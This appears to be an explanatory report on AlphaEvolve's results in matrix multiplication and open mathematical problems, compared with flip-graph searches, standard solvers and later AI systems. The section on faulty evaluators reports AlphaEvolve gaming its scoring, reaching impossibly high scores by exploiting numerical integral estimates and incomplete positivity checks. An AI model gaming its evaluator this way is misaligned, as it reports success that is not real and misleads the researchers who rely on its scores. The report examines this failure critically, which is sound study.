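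AlphaTensor began without any known scheme, while AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, which had already learned from large amounts of human writing and code, including standard methods of optimisation. This makes AlphaEvolve much quicker to apply to a new problem. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up each problem.

AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve look for the same kind of matrix multiplication scheme, but they search for it differently. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve an ordinary numerical optimisation program, broadly like Smirnov's, and let it rewrite how the program searches. The evaluator rounds the final coefficients to the nearest multiple of ½ so that it can test the scheme exactly. AlphaEvolve's schemes can therefore include coefficients of ½, which Fawzi and colleagues did not allow in AlphaTensor's.

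### How much the model and the search contribute

Novikov and colleagues tested five weaker versions of AlphaEvolve on finding matrix multiplication schemes. The first had no evolution, so the models received the same starting program every time. The second had no background information in its prompts, and the third used only a single small language model. The fourth left out the instructions that the model writes for itself, and the fifth could change only the function that measures how far a scheme is from being correct. All five did worse than the full system. The first two also did worse on a second problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one.

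The version without evolution shows that good models are not enough if they keep starting again. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes a matrix multiplication program that took 15 successive changes to develop. Without evolution, a model would have to make all of them in a single reply. The version with the small model shows that the quality of the suggestions also matters, which was not the case for FunSearch.

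These tests can't show how much of the improvement came from the language model and how much from the search. The white paper plots a combined score averaged over three runs, so readers can't tell how many multiplications each part saved. More importantly, the tests didn't try replacing the language model with random edits, or the whole system with a simpler search using the same computing power. AlphaTensor's tests also lacked a comparison with a simpler search, and later results from flip graphs showed how much that comparison mattered.

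Georgiev and colleagues compared how well two models could beat a published bound in a problem about functions. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls, but it cost roughly a fifteenth as much per unit of text read and a thirtieth as much per unit written. Running it many times was the most economical way to beat the bound, at a total cost of a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions. Even so, some runs with the strongest model did better when a weaker one was also used occasionally, perhaps because it added variety.

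AlphaEvolve's results also depend on the user's knowledge, and the amount of human help behind them can vary considerably. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem wrote the prompt. In one experiment, it could not match a known construction until they added the achievable size to the prompt. It then found several constructions of that size without being shown one. Kauers and Moosbauer had similarly known from AlphaTensor's result that 47 multiplications were possible when they looked for their own scheme.

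### When the evaluator is wrong or incomplete

An evaluator protects AlphaEvolve only from the language model mistakes it can detect. In the five-circle example, suppose the evaluator required the centres to lie inside the square but did not measure their distance from the sides. The program from the second round would set d = 0, putting four centres exactly on the corners. It would score 0.354, far above the true maximum, even though most of each corner circle would lie outside the square.

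Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit its evaluator on the first problem they tried. They were looking for a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to its total size. The score involved integrals, or areas under curves, which the evaluator estimated numerically. When AlphaEvolve could propose any function, it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited these estimates. The resulting score was impossibly high, since an earlier proof shows that no function can score above 0.411.

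Such an estimate can be far too low. If a program samples a function only at multiples of 0.1, a function that is zero at those points and large everywhere else appears to have no area. Dividing by an area that is much too small then gives an enormous score. Georgiev and colleagues saw similar failures when an evaluator checked only a limited number of points to decide whether a function was positive everywhere, and when an experiment relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models. A search that tries thousands of programs and keeps the highest-scoring ones readily finds such errors, because they raise the score.

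AlphaTensor's check for an array of zeros was complete, and so were AlphaDev's tests for sorting three numbers. For larger programs, complete tests are often impossible. When AlphaEvolve sped up code for a heavily used transformer model, the evaluator compared outputs on random inputs, and human experts then had to confirm that the final version was correct for all inputs.

An evaluator can be correct and still guide the search poorly. On a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues used a score based on the distances between the cylinders instead of counting how many touched. This worked better and faster because the score rewards an arrangement for getting closer to a solution. Romera-Paredes and colleagues give proving theorems as an example of a task for which they saw no suitable score of this kind.

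Some qualities are also hard to express as a formula. AlphaEvolve can ask a language model to grade a program's simplicity, but this brings back the kind of judgement the evaluator was meant to replace. In much of natural science, testing a candidate requires a physical experiment, and Novikov and colleagues call the need for an automatic evaluator the system's main limitation. In mathematics, a high score on the sizes the evaluator tests does not prove that a pattern holds for every size, or that nothing better exists.

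Georgiev and colleagues changed their approach after the problem with the integrals. If they tried it again, they would use search mode and allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. These functions are flat on each step, so a program can calculate the areas under them exactly.

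## What did AlphaEvolve add to the multiplication of small matrices?

In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported better schemes for 14 matrix formats. The most publicised multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's scheme applied twice. Unlike AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme, it works for real and complex numbers.

### Rewriting a numerical search

AlphaEvolve found these schemes by rewriting a numerical optimisation program. The starting program takes, say, 48 terms, fills their lists u, v and w with random numbers, and measures how far the sum of the terms is from the multiplication tensor T. It then calculates how a small change in each coefficient would affect this error, shifts all the coefficients slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

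Such a search can get stuck at a point where every small change increases the error. It can also reach a tiny error with coefficients that don't give a correct algorithm when rounded. Many of AlphaEvolve's edits address these two problems. The rewritten program adds random noise to the coefficients, reducing it as the run goes on, and sometimes replaces a few coefficients with random values when it calculates the error. It also adds a growing penalty for coefficients that are far from any whole number or half-integer, and another penalty for large coefficients.

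Novikov and colleagues call these changes highly non-trivial, but most of them are individually familiar from neural network training. AlphaEvolve mainly contributed a combination and a range of settings that suited this problem.

The evaluator scored each program by running it on several formats from many random starting points. It recorded the lowest rank the program reached in each format and how many of the starts reached that rank. The count allowed evolution to favour a more reliable program before any program reached a lower rank.

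The researchers made some of the important choices. For example, the starting program already used complex coefficients, so AlphaEvolve did not have to introduce them. For some formats, the researchers also got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program, although the 4×4 result came from a simple starting program.

### Fourteen formats

AlphaEvolve matched the best known rank in 17 of the 20 formats with sides from 2 to 5, including Moosbauer and Poole's 93 for 5×5×5, and improved it in the other three, 2×4×5, 4×4×4 and 4×4×5. Its other 11 improvements were in formats with a side of 6, 7 or 8. Most saved one or two multiplications, and the largest saved three.

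The total of 14 slightly overstates AlphaEvolve's contribution. A 4×8 matrix is two 4×4 matrices side by side, so the new rank of 96 for 4×4×8 is twice the rank of 48 for 4×4×4. The old record of 98 was likewise twice 49. For 4×5×6, the University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, part of an online catalogue of records, credits the rank of 90 to Kauers and Wood, whose flip graph paper appeared shortly before AlphaEvolve.

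The 2×4×5 result deserved more attention than it got. AlphaEvolve lowered the record from 33 multiplications to 32. The old record came from a general construction that John Hopcroft and Leslie Kerr published in 1971, so it was almost as old as Strassen's scheme.

It is hard to say how efficient the search was. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that DeepMind had not published how much computing, human time and trial and error the results took. Flip graph researchers usually report at least which machines they used.

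### The scheme with 48 multiplications

The new 4×4 scheme never swaps the order of the factors in a product, so a program can apply it recursively. Its exponent is about 2.792, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's scheme. Multiplying matrices of size 1,024 (4⁵) takes five rounds and 48⁵ multiplications, or about 255 million. Strassen's scheme takes 282 million, so the reduction grows from 2% after one round to almost 10% after five.

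Algorithms for larger formats already had lower exponents than the 48-multiplication scheme. Schwartz and Zwecher (2025), in *Towards Faster Feasible Matrix Multiplication by Trilinear Aggregation*, note that an algorithm Victor Pan published in 1982 has an exponent of about 2.7734 and works for matrices of feasible size. Before AlphaEvolve, theorists had reached 2.371 with methods that are faster only for matrices too large to use in practice. The 48-multiplication scheme was therefore a record for its format but did not change the general bound on the exponent.

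Davis also doubted that the scheme had much practical value. Each complex multiplication takes three ordinary ones, so he calculated that multiplying matrices of ordinary numbers would take at least 50 multiplications, if only one of the scheme's 48 were complex, and as many as 144 if all of them were. Even 50 is more than the 49 that Strassen's method needs.

### Was it the first advance in 56 years?

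The white paper's abstract calls the scheme "the first improvement, after 56 years, over Strassen's algorithm in this setting". Many reports dropped "in this setting", which excludes some earlier results, such as AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme for arithmetic modulo 2.

There are also much older methods that use fewer than 49 multiplications for ordinary numbers. They rely on the fact that xy = yx, as in this identity, which Shmuel Winograd published in 1968:

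```
a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂
```

The right-hand side has three multiplications instead of two. But a₁a₂ involves only a row of A, and b₁b₂ only a column of B, so a program can calculate each once and reuse it for several entries of the result. For 4×4 matrices, the 16 entries need two new products each, or 32 in total. The four rows and four columns also need two each, which adds 16 and brings the total to 48. This method appeared a year before Strassen's paper. Abraham Waksman soon reduced the total to 46, and Andreas Rosowski later found another method with 46.

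Expanding the right-hand side gives b₂a₂, but the matrix product needs a₂b₂, so the method fails for blocks. Novikov and colleagues note in a footnote that methods of this kind are not decompositions of the tensor T and can't be used recursively on larger matrices. This is a good reply, because a scheme affects the exponent only through recursion. Still, someone who only wants to multiply two 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers has been able to do it with 46 multiplications for over fifty years.

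Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, mention that Igor Kaporin had announced a scheme similar to AlphaEvolve's in November 2024. Kaporin searched for complex-valued schemes using nonlinear least squares, a conventional numerical method that involves no language model. On this account, AlphaEvolve was about six months too late to be the first below 49 multiplications, even in its own setting. Its scheme does have the advantage that it can be written without complex numbers, unlike Kaporin's.

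### Removing the complex numbers

Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic showed this in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (June 2025), within weeks of DeepMind's announcement. They used a change of basis, the same operation that produced AlphaTensor's many different boards.

Dumas and colleagues suspected that AlphaEvolve's scheme might be a simpler scheme into which a change of basis had introduced complex numbers. The same thing can be done to Strassen's scheme. If the second row of A is multiplied by i, the square root of −1, the second row of the result is also multiplied by i, and multiplying that row by −i restores it. The first product becomes (a₁₁ + i a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), so the scheme now contains unnecessary complex numbers. Using the symmetries of AlphaEvolve's scheme and some "educated guesses", Dumas and colleagues found a change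 of basis that left only rational coefficients. The new scheme multiplies matrices of ordinary numbers using 48 ordinary multiplications, which answers Davis's objection about complex ones.

The scheme's extra additions outweigh its saving in multiplications. By Dumas and colleagues' formula, full recursion at n = 1,024 takes about 3.05 billion operations in total, compared with 1.97 billion for Strassen's original scheme and 2.15 billion for the usual method. The University of Lille's catalogue lists a 2026 variant that needs far fewer additions and would bring the total down to about 1.9 billion. That is slightly fewer than Strassen's original scheme takes, but there are also versions of Strassen's scheme with fewer additions.

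In their 2026 paper, Dumas and colleagues tried to reduce rounding errors instead. Their new variant has a growth factor of 224 each time the matrices quadruple in size, down from 288 for their first rational version. Strassen's scheme is still better by this measure, with a factor of 12 × 12 = 144 over two doublings. But if the magnitude of a matrix is measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, rather than by its largest entry, the new variant is better, with a factor of about 27 compared with 47 for Strassen's. In tests on random matrices, the new variant was almost always more accurate than the other fast schemes they tried.

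### What flip graphs found in the same formats

Flip graph searches, which make random changes to correct schemes, soon matched some of AlphaEvolve's other records. In *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (October 2025), Kauers and Wood linked the flip graphs of different formats into one network, so that a search can move to a neighbouring format by adding or removing a row or column. They reported improvements in about thirty formats.

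Nine of AlphaEvolve's schemes worked mod 2 and could serve as starting points for walks. Walks from seven of them reduced the number of multiplications for 4×4×6 from 74 to 73, and a walk from the 4×4×7 scheme helped reduce the number for 4×5×7 from 109 to 104. However, every improvement that began with one of AlphaEvolve's schemes was also found another way. AlphaTensor's 5×5 scheme had given Kauers and Moosbauer a starting point they could not find themselves, but there is no sign that AlphaEvolve's schemes did the same.

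The best results came from a search that began with the usual 2×2 method and built larger schemes by joining smaller ones in every possible way. For 3×4×6, joining a 3×4×5 scheme to one extra column led to 56 multiplications. Splitting the matrices in the middle and adding the products of two 3×2×6 schemes gave a worse starting point, but the walks from there reached 54, matching AlphaEvolve.

The table shows how AlphaEvolve's fourteen records stood after this search. The ranks are for ordinary or complex numbers:

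| Format | Before | AlphaEvolve | After the search | Holder and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×4×5 | 33 | 32 | 32 | AlphaEvolve, evolved numerical search |
| 2×4×7 | 46 | 45 | 45 | AlphaEvolve, evolved numerical search |
| 2×4×8 | 52 | 51 | 51 | AlphaEvolve, evolved numerical search |
| 2×5×6 | 48 | 47 | 47 | AlphaEvolve, evolved numerical search |
| 3×4×6 | 56 | 54 | 54 | AlphaEvolve; Kauers and Wood drew level with flip graphs |
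| 3×4×7 | 66 | 63 | 63 | AlphaEvolve, evolved numerical search |
| 3×4×8 | 75 | 74 | 73 | Kauers and Wood, flip graphs |
| 3×5×6 | 70 | 68 | 68 | AlphaEvolve, evolved numerical search |
| 3×5×7 | 82 | 80 | 79 | Kauers and Wood, flip graphs |
| 4×4×4 | 49 | 48 | 48 | AlphaEvolve, evolved numerical search |
| 4×4×5 | 62 | 61 | 61 | AlphaEvolve, evolved numerical search |
| 4×4×7 | 87 | 85 | 85 | AlphaEvolve, evolved numerical search |
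| 4×4×8 | 98 | 96 | 96 | AlphaEvolve, two 4×4×4 schemes |
| 4×5×6 | 93 | 90 | 90 | Kauers and Wood, flip graphs, May 2025 |

Kauers and Wood also got 4×5×6 down to 89, but apparently only mod 2.

Most of AlphaEvolve's records survived. Those for 4×4×4 and 3×4×7 did so because their schemes contain ½, even in the versions without complex numbers, and a search mod 2 cannot find such schemes. For 3×4×7, the flip graph walks stopped at 64 multiplications, one more than AlphaEvolve's scheme uses. Kauers and Wood tried to avoid this limit by searching mod 3 and mod 5. The number 3 can replace ½ mod 5 because 2 × 3 = 6 = 1, and 2 can replace i because 2 × 2 = 4 = −1. These searches matched some records but broke none. A numerical search can use ½ from the start, so AlphaEvolve could find schemes that the usual flip graph programs miss.

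Flip graphs have the advantage of simpler coefficients. Kauers and Wood's 3×4×8 scheme was an exception at first, because converting it to ordinary numbers produced fractions whose denominators involved twelve primes. In March 2026 Perminov found versions of this scheme and the 3×5×7 one with only whole-number coefficients. He also found a 3×4×6 scheme with 54 multiplications whose only coefficients are −1, 0 and 1, so a program never has to multiply by a constant.

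AlphaEvolve's schemes have also become parts of larger ones. Perminov's 4×7×15 scheme with 307 multiplications combines seven smaller products, four of which use AlphaEvolve's ranks for 2×4×7 and 2×4×8. With the old ranks, it would need 311. For 7×7 matrices, the University of Lille's catalogue lists a scheme that combines the 4×4 scheme with six smaller products and needs 249 multiplications. The earlier record, from 2017, was 250.

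## What did AlphaEvolve find on open mathematical problems, and could simpler search have found it?

In matrix multiplication and many other subjects, mathematicians look for an object that beats every known one on some numerical measure. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other problems of this kind, from analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. They report that it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases, improved on it in about 20%, and fell short in the remaining 5% or so. Each run started from a simple or random construction.

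These percentages are not success rates for open problems in general, because Novikov and colleagues picked the problems, and all of them ask for an object that a program can score. Questions that need a proof are absent. Many of the results that AlphaEvolve matched are probably already optimal and so impossible to beat. The white paper's appendix describes only the problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record.

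The improvements also vary a lot in size. The side of the smallest regular hexagon known to hold 12 hexagons of side 1 fell from 4.000 to 3.942, a difference visible in a drawing. For 26 circles in a square of side 1, the largest known sum of the radii rose only from 2.634 to 2.635.

### Spheres in 11 dimensions

The kissing number of a space is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In the plane it is six, as you can check with coins. In three dimensions it is 12. Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed in 1694 whether a thirteenth sphere could fit, and the proof that it cannot came more than two centuries later. Mathematicians know the exact number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24 (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*).

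In 11 dimensions, the best upper bound is 868 spheres. The largest known arrangement had 582 for about 40 years, until Mikhail Ganzhinov found one with 592 in 2022. AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

The evaluator placed spheres in 593 directions and added up how much they overlapped. A numerical search can bring this total very close to zero, but a proof needs an arrangement with no overlap. AlphaEvolve's final answer is therefore a list of 593 points with whole-number coordinates, in which the distance between any two points is at least as great as any point's distance from the origin. Any two of these points form a triangle with the origin, and the side joining them is at least as long as the other two sides. This means the angle at the origin is at least as large as the other two angles, so it must be at least 60°, which is enough to keep the two outer spheres from overlapping.

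The same check works in three dimensions for the 12 points with two coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and the third equal to 0. Each is √2 from the origin, and the closest pairs, such as (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), are also √2 apart.

AlphaEvolve's one extra sphere was a gain of 0.17%, and Ganzhinov had added ten. In *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe how AlphaEvolve's record was beaten in the spring of 2026. In March they opened EinsteinArena, a website where different people's AI agents submit solutions to the same problems, see the best ones so far and discuss them. One group's agent posted an arrangement of 594 spheres with very small overlaps. Another agent replaced the score with a sum of squares, which a standard least-squares method could minimise, and this reduced the remaining error from about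 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. It then found that the numbers describing the angles were almost whole, and rounding them gave an exact arrangement.

Bianchi and colleagues had agents continue from there. Rounding worked up to 600 spheres. The arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres all shared 496 points, which suggested looking for further points in a larger algebraic family. That search led to 604 spheres. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues still gave 604 as the latest figure. Their system set records in 19 other dimensions, from 25 upwards.

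### Erdős's minimum overlap problem

Paul Erdős posed this problem in 1955. The aim is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size, A and B, so that when you subtract every member of B from every member of A, the most frequent difference occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the split {1, 2} and {3, 4} gives the difference −2 twice. The split {1, 4} and {2, 3} is better because it gives −2, −1, 1 and 2 once each.

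For large n, the smallest possible count is close to a constant times n, but nobody knows the constant exactly. Upper bounds come from step functions, which give the share of the numbers in each part of the range that goes into A. Peter Swinnerton-Dyer proved that every suitable step function gives a valid bound, so nobody has to construct the split itself.

AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound on the Erdős minimum overlap constant from 0.380927 to 0.380924. The best lower bound at the time was 0.379005, so this closed about 0.15% of the gap. The previous improvement, in 2016, was several hundred times as large, lowering the bound from 0.382002 to 0.380927, according to *Erdős minimum overlap constant*, a page in an online collection of mathematical constants.

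Other systems soon lowered the upper bound further. TTT-Discover, which trains its language model during the search, reached 0.380876 in January 2026, and agents on EinsteinArena reached 0.380871. Bianchi and colleagues credit the current record, 0.380868, to another system, SimpleTES. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) raised the lower bound by 0.000115, to 0.37912. This narrowed the gap between the bounds more than all the AI improvements to the upper bound combined.

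### Sums and differences of sets

If U is a set of whole numbers, U + U is the set of all sums of two members and U − U is the set of all differences. Swapping the two members leaves a sum unchanged but reverses the sign of a difference, so most sets have more differences than sums. For example, {0, 1, 3} has six sums (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6) and seven differences (the whole numbers from −3 to 3).

The open problem concerns how extreme this imbalance can become for two very large sets A and B. Suppose that A + B has at most some fixed multiple of A's number of members. The question is for which exponents θ the set A − B can still have about |A + B|^θ members, where the bars stand for the size of a set. Katalin Gyarmati, François Hennecart and Imre Ruzsa proved in 2007 that a single set U, containing 0 and no negative numbers, gives a lower bound on the best exponent:

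θ ≥ 1 + log(|U − U| / |U + U|) / log(2 max(U) + 1)

For {0, 1, 3} this is 1 + log(7/6) / log 7, or about 1.079. Gyarmati, Hennecart and Ruzsa reached 1.14465. AlphaEvolve found a set of 2,003 numbers that gives 1.1479, then one of 54,265 numbers that gives 1.1584. This was a more substantial gain than the other two. According to *The Gyamarti-Hennecart-Ruzsa sum-difference constant*, from the same online collection, no set can give a value above 1.25, so AlphaEvolve covered about 13% of the distance from 1.14465 to that limit.

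AlphaEvolve's results came out on 14 May 2025, and before the end of the month Gerbicz (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)*, raised the bound to 1.173050, a slightly larger step than AlphaEvolve's own. Gerbicz's set has more than 10^43,546 members, too many for any computer to list, so an evaluator that counts sums one at a time could never score it. Gerbicz instead described the set by an explicit construction and calculated the sizes with a free library for very large numbers. Soon afterwards Zheng (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets*, reached 1.173077 as the limit of a sequence of such sets. By mid-2026 *A curated collection of optimization constants* listed a bound of 1.1740744.

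AlphaEvolve was at a disadvantage here because it searched for one sufficiently good finite set, while Gerbicz and Zheng worked with a family of sets whose sums and differences they could count by formula.

### The study of 67 problems

In November 2025, Georgiev and three colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, published a much larger test, on 67 problems. They included problems that mathematicians had already solved, and set out to report everything they tried, even briefly, so their paper gives a better idea of AlphaEvolve's failures than the white paper does. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known result on most of the problems and improved it on several.

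Two problems about adding random numbers show how the improvements came about. The first is to choose a distribution on the interval from −¼ to ¼ so that, when two numbers are drawn from it independently, the probability density of their sum has the lowest possible peak. A uniform distribution gives a peak of 2. Mathematicians had reached 1.5099, and AlphaEvolve's first result was 1.5053. Georgiev and colleagues then told AlphaEvolve about a numerical method from the earlier work, which picks a promising direction of change and moves the best distance along it. After that, AlphaEvolve reached 1.5032.

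The second problem is to make the density of the sum as flat as possible, on a scale where 1 would be perfect. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Christopher Boyer and Zane Kun Li then reached 0.9016 using gradient-based optimisation, the standard method that AlphaEvolve had rewritten for matrix multiplication. Georgiev and colleagues responded by running AlphaEvolve for longer. After a few hours it also switched to gradient-based methods, and it eventually reached 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps.

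On another problem, AlphaEvolve needed human help to beat the record. A difference basis for the numbers from 1 to n is a set in which each of those numbers is the difference of two members. For n = 6, {0, 1, 4, 6} works. A basis's score is the square of its size divided by n, here 16/6 or about 2.667, and lower is better. Unaided, AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571. It reached 2.6390 after Georgiev and colleagues gave it correct code for a classical construction called Singer difference sets.

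A third difficulty came up when Georgiev and colleagues wanted a general rule instead of a single answer. In the Kakeya needle problem, the task is to slide n thin triangles, each pointing in a different direction, over one another so that they cover as little area as possible. For a given n, AlphaEvolve beat a published construction by Uri Keich within one or two hours. But when it was asked for a short, readable program that works for every n, its programs did worse than Keich's construction for large n. They improved only after a hint to start from Keich's idea.

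Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics, but that nobody had found because it takes time to hit on the right combination of standard ideas. They don't think it is the right tool for problems that need a deep new insight. They also accept that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. They suggest using systems like it to sort problems by difficulty, with the label "AlphaEvolve-hard" for problems these systems can't make progress on.

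### From patterns to proofs

Some of the most interesting results came from asking AlphaEvolve for a rule that works for every problem size, an approach Georgiev and colleagues call *generalizer mode*. The evaluator scores each program on many sizes at once, in the hope that the program finds a pattern. Showing AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small sizes often helped, perhaps because this favours simple ideas over detailed fits.

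They tried this on Kakeya sets in arithmetic mod p, where p is a prime. Each point has three coordinates from 0 to p − 1, so there are p³ points, and a Kakeya set has to contain a complete line in every direction. The goal is to use as few points as possible. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5, this means that 53 of the 125 points are enough to contain a line in each of the 31 directions. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived the formula and proved it, and AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, turned the proof into a form that a computer can check completely. The gain itself is small. An earlier construction had the same p³ and p² terms, and only the remainder is better.

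In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves, which were too advanced for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. They found that AlphaEvolve's set was close to one in an earlier paper, which they had not given to AlphaEvolve. They think ordinary numerical experiments could have led to the same set, but only with a lot of time.

Mathematicians did more of the work on Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets. For every point, a Nikodym set contains all of some line through that point, except perhaps the point itself. AlphaEvolve proposed a three-dimensional construction built from complicated surfaces, which Deep Think had trouble analysing. The mathematicians simplified the construction by replacing its surfaces, then added a probabilistic argument. The result was better than AlphaEvolve's construction and any known before, and Tao wrote a separate paper about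 it.

Other researchers have used AlphaEvolve in a similar way. *Large solution-free sets via combinatorial degenerations* (2026) acknowledges AlphaEvolve's help with computer searches, but its authors supplied the ideas and proofs. Georgiev and colleagues mention work in complexity theory by Ansh Nagda and colleagues, who used AlphaEvolve to show that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately, including the metric travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places.

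For most of these problems, a construction can prove a bound in only one direction. An arrangement of spheres, for example, proves a lower bound on the kissing number but can't rule out a larger value. This limit matters in a problem studied by Nets Katz and Tao. Take a collection of pairs of numbers with at most N distinct first numbers, N distinct second numbers and N distinct sums. The number of distinct differences is then at most N to some power, and the problem is to find the smallest power that always works. *A New Record for the Katz-Tao Sum-Difference Exponent* (2026) reports that AI search raised the lower bound, about 1.779, only in the eighth decimal place. New proofs in 2026 moved the upper bound much more, from 1.8333 to 1.8263.

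### Geometry with standard software

Gerbicz beat AlphaEvolve with mathematical insight. For the geometry problems, it may be enough to write the problem down. To pack 26 circles into a square of side 1, call the centre of each circle (xᵢ, yᵢ) and its radius rᵢ. The task is to make the sum of the radii as large as possible under these conditions:

```
rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ   and   rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ      for every circle
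(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)²           for every pair
```

The first line keeps the circles inside the square and the second keeps them from overlapping. There are 78 unknowns and 325 pairs of circles. Companies and universities have spent decades developing general-purpose solvers for problems of this form, and a user can enter these conditions with little or no change.

Timo Berthold and colleagues tried off-the-shelf solvers on several of AlphaEvolve's problems in 2026. *HeurEvo* (2026), which reuses their formulations, lists packing circles in a square and in a rectangle, packing hexagons in a hexagon, and arranging points to minimize the ratio of the largest distance between any two to the smallest. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026) also examines whether such solvers can match or beat algorithms that language models discover, and reports improved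 solutions to packing problems. Unlike AlphaEvolve, these solvers can often give a bound on how much better than their solution any arrangement could be, and sometimes a proof that none is better.

This approach suits problems with a few dozen unknowns and simple formulas. It would be much harder to apply to a step function with 50,000 steps or to a rule that must work for every prime.

Even when a language model writes the search program, the program tends to consist of standard methods. TTT-Discover's program for the minimum overlap problem combines gradient descent with two old methods for escaping dead ends, random hill climbing and simulated annealing. *EvoX* (2026), a paper on another evolutionary system, describes a gradient-based program for a variant of the lowest-peak problem in which the function may also take negative values. An expert could have written either program, but AlphaEvolve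 and its successors save the expert from having to work out which combination of methods suits each problem.

### Sampling without evolution

Another way to simplify AlphaEvolve is to keep the language model and remove the evolution. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) tested this as a baseline in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, the paper on TTT-Discover. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 25,600 independent attempts and kept the best.

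The table compares this baseline with other results on three problems. For the first two, lower is better, and for the third, higher is better:

| Method | Minimum overlap | Lowest peak | Flattest density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 |
| AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | 0.380924 | 1.5053 | 0.8962 |
| AlphaEvolve, November 2025 | 0.380924 | 1.5032 | 0.961 |
| 25,600 separate attempts | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
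| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50286 | – |
| EinsteinArena, May 2026 | 0.380871 | 1.50286 | 0.9626 |

On the minimum overlap problem, the baseline improved on the human record by about seven times as much as AlphaEvolve did, which surprised Yuksekgonul and colleagues. Evolution was unnecessary for that result. But on the lowest-peak problem the baseline did not match the best human result, and on the third problem its result fell between those of AlphaEvolve's two attempts. Whether it helps to build on earlier attempts evidently depends on the problem. TTT-Discover beat the baseline on the first two problems, so adjusting the model during the search seems to have been worth the extra effort there.

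*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) makes the case more generally, using nine problems from the white paper, and stresses how much a result depends on the knowledge people put into the set-up. One of the nine, an inequality about how tightly a function and its frequency spectrum can both be concentrated, is a good example. AlphaEvolve improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Earlier mathematicians had already worked out what form a good function should take, so AlphaEvolve had to choose only three coefficients. Multiplying all three by the same number changes nothing, so there are at most two free choices. An ordinary program could search a space that small almost exhaustively. Novikov and colleagues note that the new function is very similar to the old one.

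Other evolutionary systems also report matching or beating AlphaEvolve on some problems. *EvoX* reports doing so on five of seven problems within 100 rounds. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source system, reports the same for five of nine. It also compares its results with those of ThetaEvolve, which trains its model during the search, as TTT-Discover does. It is unclear whether these systems use less compute than AlphaEvolve, because DeepMind has not published how many rounds its runs took.

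EinsteinArena provides the longest list of broken records. By May 2026 its agents had improved 11 of 15 scores, nine of them AlphaEvolve's. One improvement, to the sum of radii for 21 circles in a rectangle, changed only the seventh decimal place. Another raised the score on a problem connected with the prime number theorem from 0.921 to 0.995, but AlphaEvolve had done poorly on that problem, and Bianchi and colleagues mention that people already knew substantially better solutions. The other four scores still stood, including those for 26 circles in a square and for difference bases.

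### Knowing that a better value exists

Most of these comparisons give the later system an advantage. Its developers could choose problems on which AlphaEvolve had just shown that progress was possible, and they had a precise statement of each problem, a way to score solutions and a number to beat. They often also used newer language models. *EvoX*, for instance, used GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, while the version of AlphaEvolve in the white paper used Gemini 2.0.

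Giving AlphaEvolve only a target can help a great deal. Georgiev and colleagues used it to search for small Nikodym sets in a plane of q² points, where q is the square of a prime, and it matched a known construction only after they put that construction's size in the prompt. Its sets left out roughly q log q points without the hint and about q^1.5 with it. For q = 10,201, the square of 101, that is about 94,000 points compared with about a million.

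AlphaEvolve benefited from other people's results in the same way. It was run again on the flattest-density problem because Boyer and Li had shown that a higher score was possible. A fair comparison would therefore use problems on which neither side has seen an improvement, and would give both sides the same model and budget. No published comparison quite meets these conditions.

There is also some evidence that AlphaEvolve's results can be hard to beat. After its result on the lowest-peak problem came out, the mathematician Damek Davis tried many optimisation methods on the problem, and none improved on it. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that these methods failed because the best functions are so irregular. The improvement from 1.5032 to 1.5029 came from systems that also use language models.

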